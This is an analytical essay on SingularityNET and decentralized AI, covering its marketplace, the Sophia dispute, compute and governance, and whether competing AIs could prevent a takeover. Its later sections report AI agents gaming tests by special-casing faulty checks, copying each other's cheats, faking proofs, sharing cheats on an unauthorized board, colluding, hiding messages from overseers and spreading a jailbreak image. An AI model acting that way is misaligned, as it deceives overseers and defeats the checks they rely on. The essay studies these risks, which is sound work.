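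SingularityNET also announced a partnership with Ping An, another of China's five largest insurers. Ledger Insights' *Ping An partners with public blockchain SingularityNET for AI* reported that they would start with reading text from images, computer vision and training models. These were sensible choices for an insurer, which has to process many forms and photographs of damaged cars. Neither insurance deal seems to have produced public results. Companies often keep such work private, so some of it may have been useful, but none of these announcements is evidence that the marketplace has large customers.

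*SingularityNET (AGIX)'s 2024 Report Highlights Advances in AI and AGI* (Morano, 2025) summarizes the achievements the company chose to report for 2024. They include AIRIS, a system that learns by acting in the video game Minecraft, and a music laboratory that acquired 170,000 hours of audio to train its models. The summary mentions better tools for the marketplace but does not mention customers or revenue. It also lists the alpha release of Hyperon. The ASI Alliance later dated that release to November 2025, so there may have been an earlier, more limited version.

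### The Sophia dispute

SingularityNET got much of its early attention from Sophia, the robot that announced its token sale. Hanson Robotics first switched Sophia on in 2016. It has a rubbery, expressive face and cameras that let it follow people with its eyes. Sophia was interviewed like a celebrity on television shows and at conferences, and Saudi Arabia declared it a citizen in October 2017, two months before the sale. Goertzel had an interest in both companies. His Milken Institute biography lists him as chief executive of SingularityNET and chief scientist of Hanson Robotics.

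For speeches, the robot Sophia recited words that people had written in advance, with suitable expressions. In conversation, it worked much like a chatbot, matching what it heard to prepared answers and sometimes looking up a fact such as the weather. Researchers also connected it to OpenCog for experiments. Audiences could not easily tell which of these they were watching, and a person had most likely written its witty remarks about the fate of humanity beforehand.

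In January 2018 Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research, attacked an interview with the robot Sophia on Business Insider's technology channel. He said that Sophia was to AI what conjuring is to real magic, suggested the name "Potemkin AI," and accused the channel of being complicit in a scam. Sophia's Twitter account replied that the robot was "a bit hurt." LeCun answered that this reply also came from the people behind Sophia. He wrote that the robot was a puppet with no feelings, no opinions and no understanding of its own words.

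Goertzel replied that he had never pretended Sophia was close to human-level intelligence, which was true of his more careful statements. Two months earlier he had told The Verge that he would not call any of the robot's software AGI, though he thought its combination of perception, movement and dialogue was cutting-edge. He also said that a smiling robot face made people feel AGI might be near, and that he would rather people overestimate the chances of human-level AI than think it hopeless, as they had for most of his career.

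LeCun and Goertzel therefore largely agreed about what the software could do, but disagreed about whether it was acceptable to let the public believe it could do more. LeCun worked for one of the companies that SingularityNET hoped to challenge, but Goertzel's own account of the software supports LeCun's main point. A post in which a robot complains of hurt feelings is hard to defend as an educational simplification.

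Goertzel's defense is much weaker for someone selling tokens than it might be for an artist or a teacher who wants people to take an idea seriously, because a buyer who thinks AGI is close will probably pay more for a share in a network that promises to produce it. Sophia's abilities had no bearing on whether the marketplace would work, so LeCun's criticism was not a judgment on SingularityNET's contracts or on OpenCog. It did damage the founders' credibility, which mattered because buyers in 2017 had little else to judge by.

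### Old services with a new way to pay

A later criticism is about the business rather than the publicity. In *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, Mafrur (2025), who works on applied finance at Macquarie University, reviewed the leading projects that combine AI with a token and asked whether their decentralization was an illusion. Of the ten tokens Mafrur compared in detail, only Cortex is listed as running its AI on the blockchain itself. The others do all or most of the work on ordinary servers. SingularityNET does too, because blockchains are too slow and expensive for running its AI.

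Mafrur accepts that this is practical, but objects that the blockchain's guarantees then cover the payments but not the AI, which is what the customer wants. He argues that many of these projects copy the ordinary business of selling AI over the internet and add a token for payments and votes. He says the services on SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol often differ little from what people can already get elsewhere, sometimes for free.

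He also describes a problem any new marketplace has. Developers don't want to list services where there are no customers, and customers don't want to come until there are enough good services. A large cloud company can get past this with its existing customers and its own money. A token project has to attract both groups at once, and makes this harder by asking customers to set up a digital wallet and buy tokens first. A bakery that wants software to take telephone orders, for example, would need a strong reason to learn about Ethereum when it could give Amazon a credit card number and start the same afternoon.

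In SingularityNET's favor, Mafrur writes that a marketplace like this could help break up the oligopoly in AI and widen access to it. He credits SingularityNET with "significant strides in infrastructure and vision," and with using payment channels to get around the slowness of blockchains. He thinks a central foundation can help a project carry out upgrades efficiently, though this advantage comes from being less decentralized. He also calls adoption "gradual yet steadily expanding," with uses in medical research, translation, robotics and finance.

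This last judgment is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same review, where Mafrur says that SingularityNET's and Ocean's overall traction "remains limited" and that usage is modest across such platforms. He gives no numbers for either claim. They could both be true if the marketplace were growing slowly from a very small base. But his two examples of adoption, Rejuve, which works on aging, and NuNet, which works on shared computing, both grew out of SingularityNET's circle, so they are little evidence of outside demand.

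Mafrur is also generous in describing services that call and pay each other without human help as part of "an emerging machine-to-machine economy." The payments are possible, but SingularityNET is more modest about the rest. On the page for *ai-dsl*, its planned description language, it calls the work so far "mostly exploratory." That work has produced prototypes and experimental code rather than a finished product.

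The language is meant to let a user describe a task precisely, so that software can find services that could do it together, connect them, and prove that the combination meets the description. The first phase, which ended with a report in May 2021, tried this on services that do simple arithmetic. The software could prove, for example, that the output of a service that doubles whole numbers is always safe to send to one that accepts only even numbers. In the second phase, which ended in October 2022, the team moved on to basic machine learning and proved a property of gradient descent, the standard method of training a model by reducing its error in small steps. These are respectable research results, but they are a long way from proving that a translation will still make sense after another company's program has summarized it.

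Mafrur's main criticism seems right, but such a marketplace could still be useful. A new way to pay can help developers in countries that the big payment companies don't serve, or customers whom a large provider has banned. SingularityNET would need to show that it has many such users, though without figures Mafrur can't rule this out.

### An audit of a partner's platform

The most detailed outside test of the ASI Alliance's software was of Agentverse, which the alliance's partner Fetch.ai developed to host AI agents. Agentverse has different code and a separate registry from SingularityNET's marketplace, so its faults are not evidence of faults in the marketplace. But the alliance offers the two as parts of one collection of tools, and Agentverse is meant to solve a similar problem, helping programs find, contact and pay each other.

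In *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, Dey and Viradecha (2026) examined Agentverse in the first quarter of 2026. They found about 204 documented endpoints, which are addresses where a program can send a particular kind of request, such as "list my agents" or "start this one." Of these, 29 worked fully with a standard login, and another 15 needed extra credentials or information. Many others returned an error because Fetch.ai had retired them or documented them before putting them into service.

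The 29 endpoints are only 14% of the total, but the other 86% cannot all be counted as broken, because Dey and Viradecha tested the endpoints by category and some of the ones that failed belonged to an old version that Fetch.ai had deliberately switched off. A developer could still create an agent, run it and search for others by combining parts of the two current versions. Most of the requests they timed took about a fifth of a second, which is reasonably fast. However, the documentation described far more than the product could do, so an AI agent that relied on it would keep running into errors.

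They also listed 62 missing capabilities in eight groups, from memory and monitoring to security. The list compares Agentverse with what they think such a platform should offer by 2030, so it includes luxuries such as insurance for agents. More seriously, Agentverse had no system for limiting what each agent could do and no lasting record of agents' actions. All agents in one account shared the same stored passwords and keys. If a user ran one agent to check the weather and another to make payments, the weather agent could access the payment agent's credentials. Agentverse also had no procedure for settling disputes when an agent took payment and did not deliver.

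Dey and Viradecha are sympathetic critics. They present the gaps as a roadmap, compare Agentverse to Amazon's cloud business in its first year, and call it the strongest decentralized foundation now available for this purpose. They praise its permissionless registration, its cryptographic identity for each agent, and its inclusion of payments in the basic design. These features show that decentralization can have practical benefits, but open registration also lets anyone run an agent on a platform with few safeguards.

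Agentverse's registry had more than 36,000 agents by March 2026, according to a separate count that Dey and Viradecha cite. The count covers registrations, so it may include abandoned experiments. Hayes (2026), in *Beyond the Token Merger*, contrasts it with Fetch.ai's own claims of 2.7 to 3 million agents. That article appears to be the work of an AI writer and wrongly credits the audit with the count, so it is only a lead for further checking. The difference may come from counting different things. The number of agents that do paid work is probably smaller than both figures, and nobody seems to have published it.

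### Compared with the leading laboratories

The founders wanted to build AGI before the large companies did, so it is fair to compare what each side has built. Hyperon has no published scores on standard tests, unlike the leading models, which have many.

Some of the best-organized evidence comes from the AGI Society, which runs the research conferences on AGI and which Goertzel was chairing in 2019. On 10 September 2026, it compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Goertzel has a reason to doubt that a competitor has built AGI, and his ties to the society might influence which tests it considers important. Those ties matter less for the scores, which come from OpenAI and ARC Prize.

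| Test | What it involves | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using ordinary computer programs | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Working out unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted to OpenAI's models | The same games, with the model's reasoning saved between moves | 99.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 57.9% |
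| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions from many subjects | 57.2% |

Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. The society stresses that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, and that ARC Prize warns against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI. The society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for two older tests, including Alan Turing's imitation game.

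OpenAI also disclosed a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing liquids always have smooth solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and checked it. The AGI Society reasonably argues that one OpenAI system does not necessarily have the skills of another, so the proof should not count toward a claim that Astra is AGI.

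SingularityNET's founders might prefer to be judged on the whole network, since they expected many programs working together to be more intelligent than any one of them. That would be fair, and researchers could test the idea by giving a difficult task to the best single service on the marketplace and then to a team of services that hire each other, to see whether the team does better at the same cost. SingularityNET does not seem to have published such a comparison. The comparison would also have to exclude services that secretly pass their work to OpenAI or Google, or the network would get credit for its competitors' models.

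Money explains part of the gap. The $53 million SingularityNET put into a supercomputer is a large sum for a project of its size. But according to Wu, IREN, a company that used to focus on Bitcoin mining, signed a single contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing for $9.7 billion, about 180 times as much. Goertzel answers that a better design needs less computing power. He may be right, but a better design should by now beat larger models on at least a few narrow tasks, and Hyperon's developers have not published an example.

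The best recent evidence for decentralized AI comes from Bittensor, a rival of SingularityNET. In early 2026, more than 70 independent operators on its network trained Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Wu reports that it matched open models already in commercial use on standard tests, and calls it the largest decentralized effort of its kind so far. This supports Goertzel's belief that people without a common employer can build capable AI, but not his belief that AGI needs a different design, because Covenant-72B is a conventional language model.

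## Whether a decentralized market can keep AGI out of one actor's hands

The strongest promise about control of AGI appears in *The Path to Robust deAGI* (short for decentralized AGI), the abstract of a talk at a Linux conference in California (Goertzel, 2026). According to Goertzel, ASI:Chain, Hyperon and "community-owned GPU clouds," which pool the chips that AI runs on, would together prevent any single corporation or state from capturing AGI. Developers would build openness into the system from the start, and participants would decide on important upgrades through the blockchain.

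A company could take over the network's AGI, or it could build a better one and ignore the network, whose rules bind only its members. Goertzel's claim therefore depends on at least four conditions:

1. The network produces or hosts AI close to the best in the world.
2. Its computing power is independent of the companies and states it hopes to restrain.
3. Its rules hold against its largest token holders.
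4. Outsiders cannot copy its work and pull ahead.

Goertzel makes a longer case in his blog post *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, which lists seven "hinges" that determine whether open or closed AGI is safer. They include whether AGI needs a giant computer, whether someone can run a copy on their own, and who ends up in charge. He thinks decentralization avoids some problems and makes others possible, not that it is automatically safe.

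The network does not yet meet the first condition with its own AI, since Hyperon has no published scores. Goertzel writes that his team is "not far from" systems that outperform the big companies' language models "in key practical ways," but he gives no date or test. Hosting good AI is easier, and ASI:Cloud already offers capable open models, but only because companies such as Meta and Alibaba gave them away.

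### Money and machines

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists the largest technology companies' capital spending plans for 2026. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to $740 billion.

| SingularityNET | Amount | Time the four companies need to spend as much |
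|---|---|---|
| First half of its hardware plan | $26.5 million | 19 minutes |
| Token sale, 2017 | $36 million | 26 minutes |
| Whole hardware plan | $53 million | 38 minutes |
| Market value of all AGIX, mid-September 2026 | $87 million | 62 minutes |

The token sale raised about 0.005% of what the four companies may spend this year. The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets one-off sums against a year's spending, and not all of that spending goes to AI. But if only a tenth did, it would still be 1,400 times the hardware plan. Investors may force cuts, since Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in, but even a 90% cut would leave the companies' total spending at 1,400 times the plan.

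It is hard to tell how much SingularityNET has spent of the $53 million it announced in July 2024. The company assigned half of the money to a first phase, which included a modular supercomputer, but did not share precise details of the deployment, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Blockchain based AI startup to invest in data center modules from Ecoblox*. In September 2025 a Swedish data center company, Conapto (2025), announced that the computing firm CUDO would install Nvidia's H200 and L40S chips in Stockholm to support SingularityNET's expansion. Singularity Compute (2025), SingularityNET's for-profit hardware arm, opened the first phase of a cluster at Conapto's site that December. Neither announcement gives the number of chips or the cost, and searches in December 2026 found no current figure for the foundation's funds.

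Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not run the Swedish cluster, which gives it some useful independence, but it is hardly a community-owned cloud. A single operator, CUDO, manages it in Conapto's data center, with chips from one manufacturer. A court order to Conapto could shut it down.

A blockchain doesn't free sellers from depending on cloud companies. According to Wu, an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 took down the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the trading platform Robinhood within minutes, while Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running. A similar outage would leave SingularityNET's payment records intact but take offline every seller whose AI runs on Amazon's machines.

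Goertzel argues that AGI will not need giant data centers. He says the neural networks best suited to Hyperon learn by a method called predictive coding, in which each part adjusts itself mostly from nearby information, so they could run on many ordinary computers with slow connections between them. Hyperon's logic and other non-neural parts would be even easier to spread out.

If he is right, the spending gap matters much less, but it still matters because an AGI that runs on ordinary computers will also run in Amazon's data centers, and Amazon could run far more of it. His argument shows how a small group might build AGI without a fortune, but to show that the group would stay ahead, he has to rely on the fourth condition, that outsiders can't copy its work.

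### Training over the internet

Other groups have tested whether scattered computers can train conventional language models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centers from communities that train models over the internet without central control. Only community training would support Goertzel's argument.

The main obstacle is communication between machines. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. When many machines share the work, they normally exchange their adjustments after every batch of data, which is easy inside one building. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, this way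 over home connections would take 5,000 years.

Researchers have found ways to reduce the traffic. With a method called DiLoCo, each machine works through as many as 500 batches alone before combining its changes with those of the others. This cuts traffic by a factor of about 500 and does little harm to the model. Developers can also round the changes to fewer digits, or send only the largest. Prime Intellect, a start-up, used DiLoCo and rounding to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. The machines worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes synchronizing.

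The separate copies of the model diverge during training, so efficiency falls as more machines join. Going from one group of machines to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a single data center to produce an equally good model.

Epoch AI concluded that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, but that getting enough computers is harder. At the end of 2025, the largest models trained this way had used about 1,000 times less computation than the leading models. The largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, had about 1/300 of the computing power of a leading data center.

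The gap has been shrinking quickly. Decentralized training projects have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading companies. If both trends continued, decentralized projects would catch up around mid-2031, two years after Goertzel's latest date for AGI.

Epoch AI doubts that decentralized networks will catch up with frontier training this decade, but its two historical comparisons show why the answer is uncertain. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had more computing power than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined at its peak. In a hundred days at that peak, it could have trained a model of GPT-4's generation, but not a leading model of 2025. Bitcoin's network grew larger, with about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data center large enough for frontier training at the time.

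The Bitcoin comparison is encouraging for SingularityNET because Bitcoin attracted all that equipment by paying its owners in tokens. But the four companies now spend $30 billion in about two weeks. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing power in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, Templar would have to more than triple in size every year to keep the 300-fold gap from widening.

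Covenant AI's work on Bittensor in 2026 shows that decentralized training has progressed but is still fragile. Independent operators on the network trained Covenant-72B, which was a real advance. But in April Covenant AI left Bittensor, complaining that important parts of its governance were less decentralized than claimed. Bittensor's token fell by more than 15%, from about $337 to $284, according to *Covenant AI's Departure Triggers Sharp Decline in Bittensor's TAO Token* (Miller, 2026). Spreading the computation across many operators had not settled who made the network's decisions.

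Large companies can use the same methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could build smaller data centers wherever the grid has spare power and run them as a single cluster. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centers. Better methods for training over slow connections therefore help both volunteers and companies that can't get enough power at one site.

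Decentralized training can also weaken government oversight of AI companies. Giant data centers are easy to find and only a few companies own them, so governments can readily enforce rules there. Goertzel argues that if AGI can run anywhere, no government can enforce a pause in its development. But inspecting the largest data centers also helps regulators restrain the companies that own them. If decentralized training makes those inspections ineffective, the public loses one of its few means of restraining the strongest company.

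### What it would cost to buy the vote

On the third condition, Goertzel concedes that the players with the most resources distort open systems and that "stake-weighted governance can be captured by whales," meaning very large token holders. He calls this capture a "live, unsolved engineering problem."

By Toon's figures, the FET stolen in September 2026 sold for about 14 cents each. At that price, half of the planned supply of 2.63 billion FET would cost about $180 million, which the four companies spend in just over two hours. Such a large purchase would push the price up sharply, but even at ten times the price, it would cost less than the companies spend in a day. A buyer might not need half of the tokens, because many holders don't vote.

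That money would not buy the whole network, because the SingularityNET Foundation decides what goes to a vote and can exclude suspicious wallets, and the alliance's council must also approve major decisions. The central control that the elected council criticized is therefore, for now, one of the better defenses against someone buying control. If the foundation gave up these powers while votes still depended on tokens, the network would be easier to buy.

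Goertzel wants ASI:Chain to give more weight to members with good reputations and to set constitutional limits on what a majority can do. The limits would help if a large holder couldn't vote to remove them. Reputation is harder to rely on, since cheats in Kolonin's simulations could buy it if they spent enough. A company that can pay for years of honest work on the network could earn a good reputation and then use the extra weight it brings.

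The marketplace could also become concentrated without anyone buying a vote. A good plumber has only so many hours, which leaves work for other plumbers, but a good AI service can take on more customers for as long as its owner can rent more chips. If one company offered the best general model at the lowest price, every program looking for a subcontractor would have a reason to hire it. The company would then build up payments, ratings and time on the market, all of which count in a seller's favor under Kolonin's formulas. It might end up doing nearly all the work even if the Registry listed 10,000 sellers.

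### Who gains most from open code

Open release often helps whoever has the most computing power. Suppose a company has 300 times as much computing power as the network, and the network publishes an idea that makes AI twice as efficient. Both can now do twice as much, so the company is still 300 times ahead. If the company also has a secret idea that triples its efficiency, its lead grows to 900 times, because the network can use only the published idea.

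Bostrom worried that when a leader publishes its work, its rivals can catch up. SingularityNET is a smaller group that publishes nearly everything, so it may just be giving the leader research it can use. Goertzel writes that others have already adopted plenty of his ideas without credit, though he mostly doesn't mind if they do something good with them.

He is more concerned about AGI, but he argues that a copy would be worth much less than the original. Someone could download the code but not the running network, with its shared knowledge, its many agents and their reputations. As more people joined, the network would improve faster, and a copy would fall further behind. He calls this "increasing returns to scale."

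Increasing returns often lead to monopoly. If the largest network always improves fastest, eventually nobody may be able to compete with it, and everything would depend on its rules. Goertzel accepts part of this. He wants "everyone's thing to be more powerful than anyone's thing," though he expects its early builders to have a privileged position for a while.

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes "cryptographic laterality," a technical way to stop people from copying the network's most dangerous abilities. It concerns inference control, the part of Hyperon that chooses the next reasoning step. Hyperon would learn this skill from long experience in many fields. Someone who stole what it learned could run a capable AGI for their own purposes, so the network would never store it in one place.

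The method relies on secret sharing and secure multiparty computation, which let several machines calculate with a secret that none of them holds in full. For example, three machines can add two secret numbers, 7 and 5, without receiving either one. The owner of the 7 splits it into 20, −15 and 2, and gives one piece to each machine. The owner of the 5 does the same with 1, 10 and −6. Each machine adds its two pieces, which gives 21, −5 and −4, and these add up to 12. A practical system would use random pieces and could require, say, any 60 of 100 machines to take part.

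Hyperon would use this for its most sensitive choices and do the rest of its reasoning normally, because encryption is slow. A machine would learn only the next step, such as "ask the chemistry group" or "refuse this task." Goertzel wants this condition to hold:

Fork(W) < θ < Cap(W)

- W is the live network, and Cap(W) is how capable it is.
- Fork(W) is the most capable system that an attacker could extract from it and run alone, with a given budget and a given amount of time.
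- θ is the level at which a separate system could cause a catastrophe.

The idea is clever and uses established cryptography, but Goertzel acknowledges its limits. An attacker could collect the network's answers over a long time and train an imitation on them. They could also fill the required group with fake accounts, or find the secret in a carelessly kept log file. The protection would also be weak at first, before the network had learned much worth protecting.

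The attacker's budget is a bigger problem for the promise to keep AGI out of one actor's hands, since a limit that stops a student may not stop a company like Microsoft. A large company would also combine whatever it learned from the network with its own models and data centers. Goertzel acknowledges that a well-resourced adversary, such as a state, can sometimes rebuild enough of the network's advantage outside it.

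If the network succeeded and the most valuable part of the AGI worked only inside it, dissatisfied users could no longer leave with a useful copy. A group that gained control of the votes would then control an AGI that nobody else could reproduce.

### The value of a weaker alternative

The network could still reduce the leading company's power without ever catching up. Suppose a clinic thinks the leading AI is worth $100 a month. An open model is worth $80 to the clinic and costs $10 to run, so it leaves the clinic $70 better off. The leading company can then charge at most $30, because at any higher price the clinic would do better with the open model. Without that alternative, the company could charge nearly $100 and more easily impose unpleasant conditions, such as a right to keep the patients' records.

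The record of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, supports this argument. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Within two weeks, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. That August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. DeepSeek had evidently put pressure on OpenAI despite having far less money. Goertzel is also broadly right that new abilities spread to other developers "within months," since the best open models remain some months behind the best closed ones.

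But most strong open models, including DeepSeek's, come from companies, whose leaders could stop publishing them whenever it suited them. Decentralized training is valuable as insurance against this. Epoch AI thinks it could lead to larger open models, though they would trail the leading ones. SingularityNET could host such models, pay for their training or help customers find them, even if Hyperon never works.

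Openness also lets outsiders check developers' claims. A researcher who has a model's parameters can repeat a test on the same version a year later, whereas a company can change a hosted model at any time. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters, but its developers reported results about level with those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, trained with a similar amount of computation. Anyone can check this comparison by downloading both models and rerunning the tests.

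A weaker alternative protects people best in ordinary commerce, where a model that is nearly as good is worth nearly as much. In a conflict, it may help very little. If an attacker's AI finds a way into a power grid, an open model that could find the same flaw only months later doesn't help the defenders. A weaker alternative may also help little if AI begins to improve itself very fast, because a lead of a few months could then become permanent.

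### Which coups a marketplace could stop

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines how a few people could use AI to seize a country. Even a dictator now needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, but that protection disappears once AI can do their jobs. The paper identifies three main dangers: exclusive access to powerful AI, AI workers loyal only to a leader, and AI with secret loyalties.

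A marketplace would help most against exclusive access. If the head of an AI company or a government kept the best systems for a small circle, that circle could plan, persuade and hack better than everyone else combined. If good AI were for sale on an open network, courts, journalists and opposition parties could get some of the same help. But that AI would have to be nearly as good as the circle's own, and the circle could buy it too.

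A president might legally replace much of the army, over successive budgets, with drones that openly obey only him. Citizens with excellent open models would still not command those drones. The country would need rules inside the army, such as a requirement that military AI refuse illegal orders, and more than one person with the power to enforce those rules.

Secret loyalties are harder to find. An engineer could train a widely used model to work normally for years and then help its maker when needed. If the model is published, outsiders can look for such a loyalty, but nobody yet has a reliable way to find one among billions of parameters. On SingularityNET's marketplace, outsiders usually couldn't inspect the model at all, because sellers keep their programs on their own servers.

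## Whether many competing AIs can prevent a misaligned takeover

Unlike an AI with a secret loyalty, a misaligned AI has goals that nobody intended, so dividing its ownership among thousands of people would not by itself make it safe. A network of AIs from different makers might help, because they could watch one another and resist if one tried to seize power. AIs that were developed in an open, cooperative setting might also turn out kinder, so fewer of them would try to seize power.

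The claim that competing AIs can prevent a takeover and the claim that the network will make AGI benevolent could each be true without the other. A dozen hostile AIs might hold each other back for years, as hostile states sometimes do, and a single benevolent AI would not need rivals to restrain it.

### When more systems lower the risk

Suppose a disaster can happen only if five AI systems all fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the risk is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. Now suppose the five systems were trained on much the same data, and there is a 5% chance that this gave all of them the same dangerous flaw. The risk rises to about 5%, or 5,000 times higher. Adding a sixth system that shared the flaw would hardly lower the risk.

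Some disasters need only one system to fail. If each of 100 systems independently has a 1% chance of releasing a deadly virus, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and each additional system raises it.

If one of the 100 systems goes wrong, the other 99 might stop it. If they stop 95% of takeover attempts, the risk of a takeover falls sharply, to about 5%. A single system with the same 1% chance of failure would still be safer, even with nothing to stop it. The others would have to stop about 99% of attempts for 100 systems to be as safe as one.

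How much protection an open network offers depends partly on the kind of disaster. An AI trying to take over an economy slowly would probably need many other systems to help it, or at least not to interfere, so rivals could be an obstacle. They would be less useful against a virus or a sudden attack on a power grid, where an attacker needs only one opening among everything the defenders have to protect. An open network also lets anyone add a system, however careless they are.

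The systems on such a network may be less independent than they look. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect a small number of similar models to power many AI agents, because few developers can afford to build the best ones. These models are trained on overlapping data and sometimes on each other's output. Many of the services on SingularityNET's Registry could therefore share the same flaws. An open network may end up with many systems that could each do harm and few that are different enough to catch problems the others miss.

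### Rivals that cooperate

The checking argument assumes that AIs with different owners will oppose each other. Hammond and colleagues call it "collusion" when AIs cooperate although people want them to compete. In 2017, many German gas stations began using software that adjusted prices automatically. Where two competitors with different owners shared a market, the software raised profit margins by 28%, apparently because each program had learned, without being told to collude, that undercutting the other did not pay.

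Language models can also hide messages in ordinary text. In one test, GPT-4 got a secret message to another model 26% of the time without being caught by an equally capable overseer, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. Both models are now obsolete, but the trend is discouraging for anyone who hopes AIs will report each other's plots. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on AI collusion is speculative or limited to simple settings.

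A group of AIs can also do harm that no member could do alone. Someone can break a cyberattack into harmless-looking steps and give each step to a different model. A marketplace makes this easy, because the attacker can buy each step from a different seller, and no seller sees the whole plan.

An attack on one agent can spread to others. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in simulated networks of up to a million agents, in which a single doctored image made an agent ignore its safety rules and pass the image on. If the number of infected agents doubled each round, it would reach a million in 20 rounds.

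AIs can cause a disaster together even if each one does what its owner wants. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-speed trading programs probably did not start the crash, but they made it worse. Each was only designed to make money for its owner, so a check that relies on finding a bad AI would not have worked.

### How cheating spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to test whether they copy each other's cheating. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the program's tests required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could cheat by adding a line that gave the wrong answer for that test.

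Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that kept a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents can also start cheating without seeing a teammate cheat. The team instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and this sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when they worked by themselves.

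The table shows how labels and warnings changed the results. The figures come from separate experiments with the same model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
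| An unlabeled cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

The AI reviewer approved only one cheat in 172, but a third of the agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat, so a reviewer can recognize bad behavior without preventing it. Warnings worked well only if they came before the system had accepted the cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. None of the agents cheated on the next problem, though cheating did persist in another experiment where agents continued the same conversation.

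These results carry over only partly to a market of rival makers. Most of the agents were copies of one model, and they were teammates that could read each other's code. Sellers on SingularityNET's marketplace keep their code private, so a programming trick would not spread this way. But a payment or a good rating could work like the "accepted" label by showing other agents what the market tolerates. In 2026, Goertzel proposed a "metahive" in which Hyperon-based agents would constantly exchange lessons. This is much closer to Vaid's setup than the marketplace is.

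Behavior did differ between makers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is the best evidence here that rival makers help, since a mixed network would contain some agents that stay honest under pressure. Those agents would still need the power to stop the others. Customers also could not rely on brand alone to find an honest agent, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

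According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent in a Google DeepMind swarm discovered that it could make an unproven claim trivially true by changing the meaning of the symbols in a mathematical statement. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent one. The swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. In a study of what appears to be the same swarm, some agents reported the cheating to the rest but had no tools to stop it.

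In July 2026, OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity test used an unauthorized message board to share ways of cheating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. The foundation suggests this is because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents all worked for one company, so the incident doesn't test how rivals would behave, and cheating on a test is very different from seizing power. But anyone who relies on AIs to police each other should explain why rivals would do better.

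### Whether an open market makes AI kinder

The setting in which an AI learns seems to affect its character. Hammond and colleagues write that agents are more likely to become cooperative if their training rewards cooperation, which supports Goertzel's hopes for a good upbringing. They add that training agents to beat each other could favor deception, aggression and spite. In a marketplace, agents cooperate when they hire each other, but sellers of the same service compete for customers. A customer usually keeps the agent that gets results, regardless of how it behaves.

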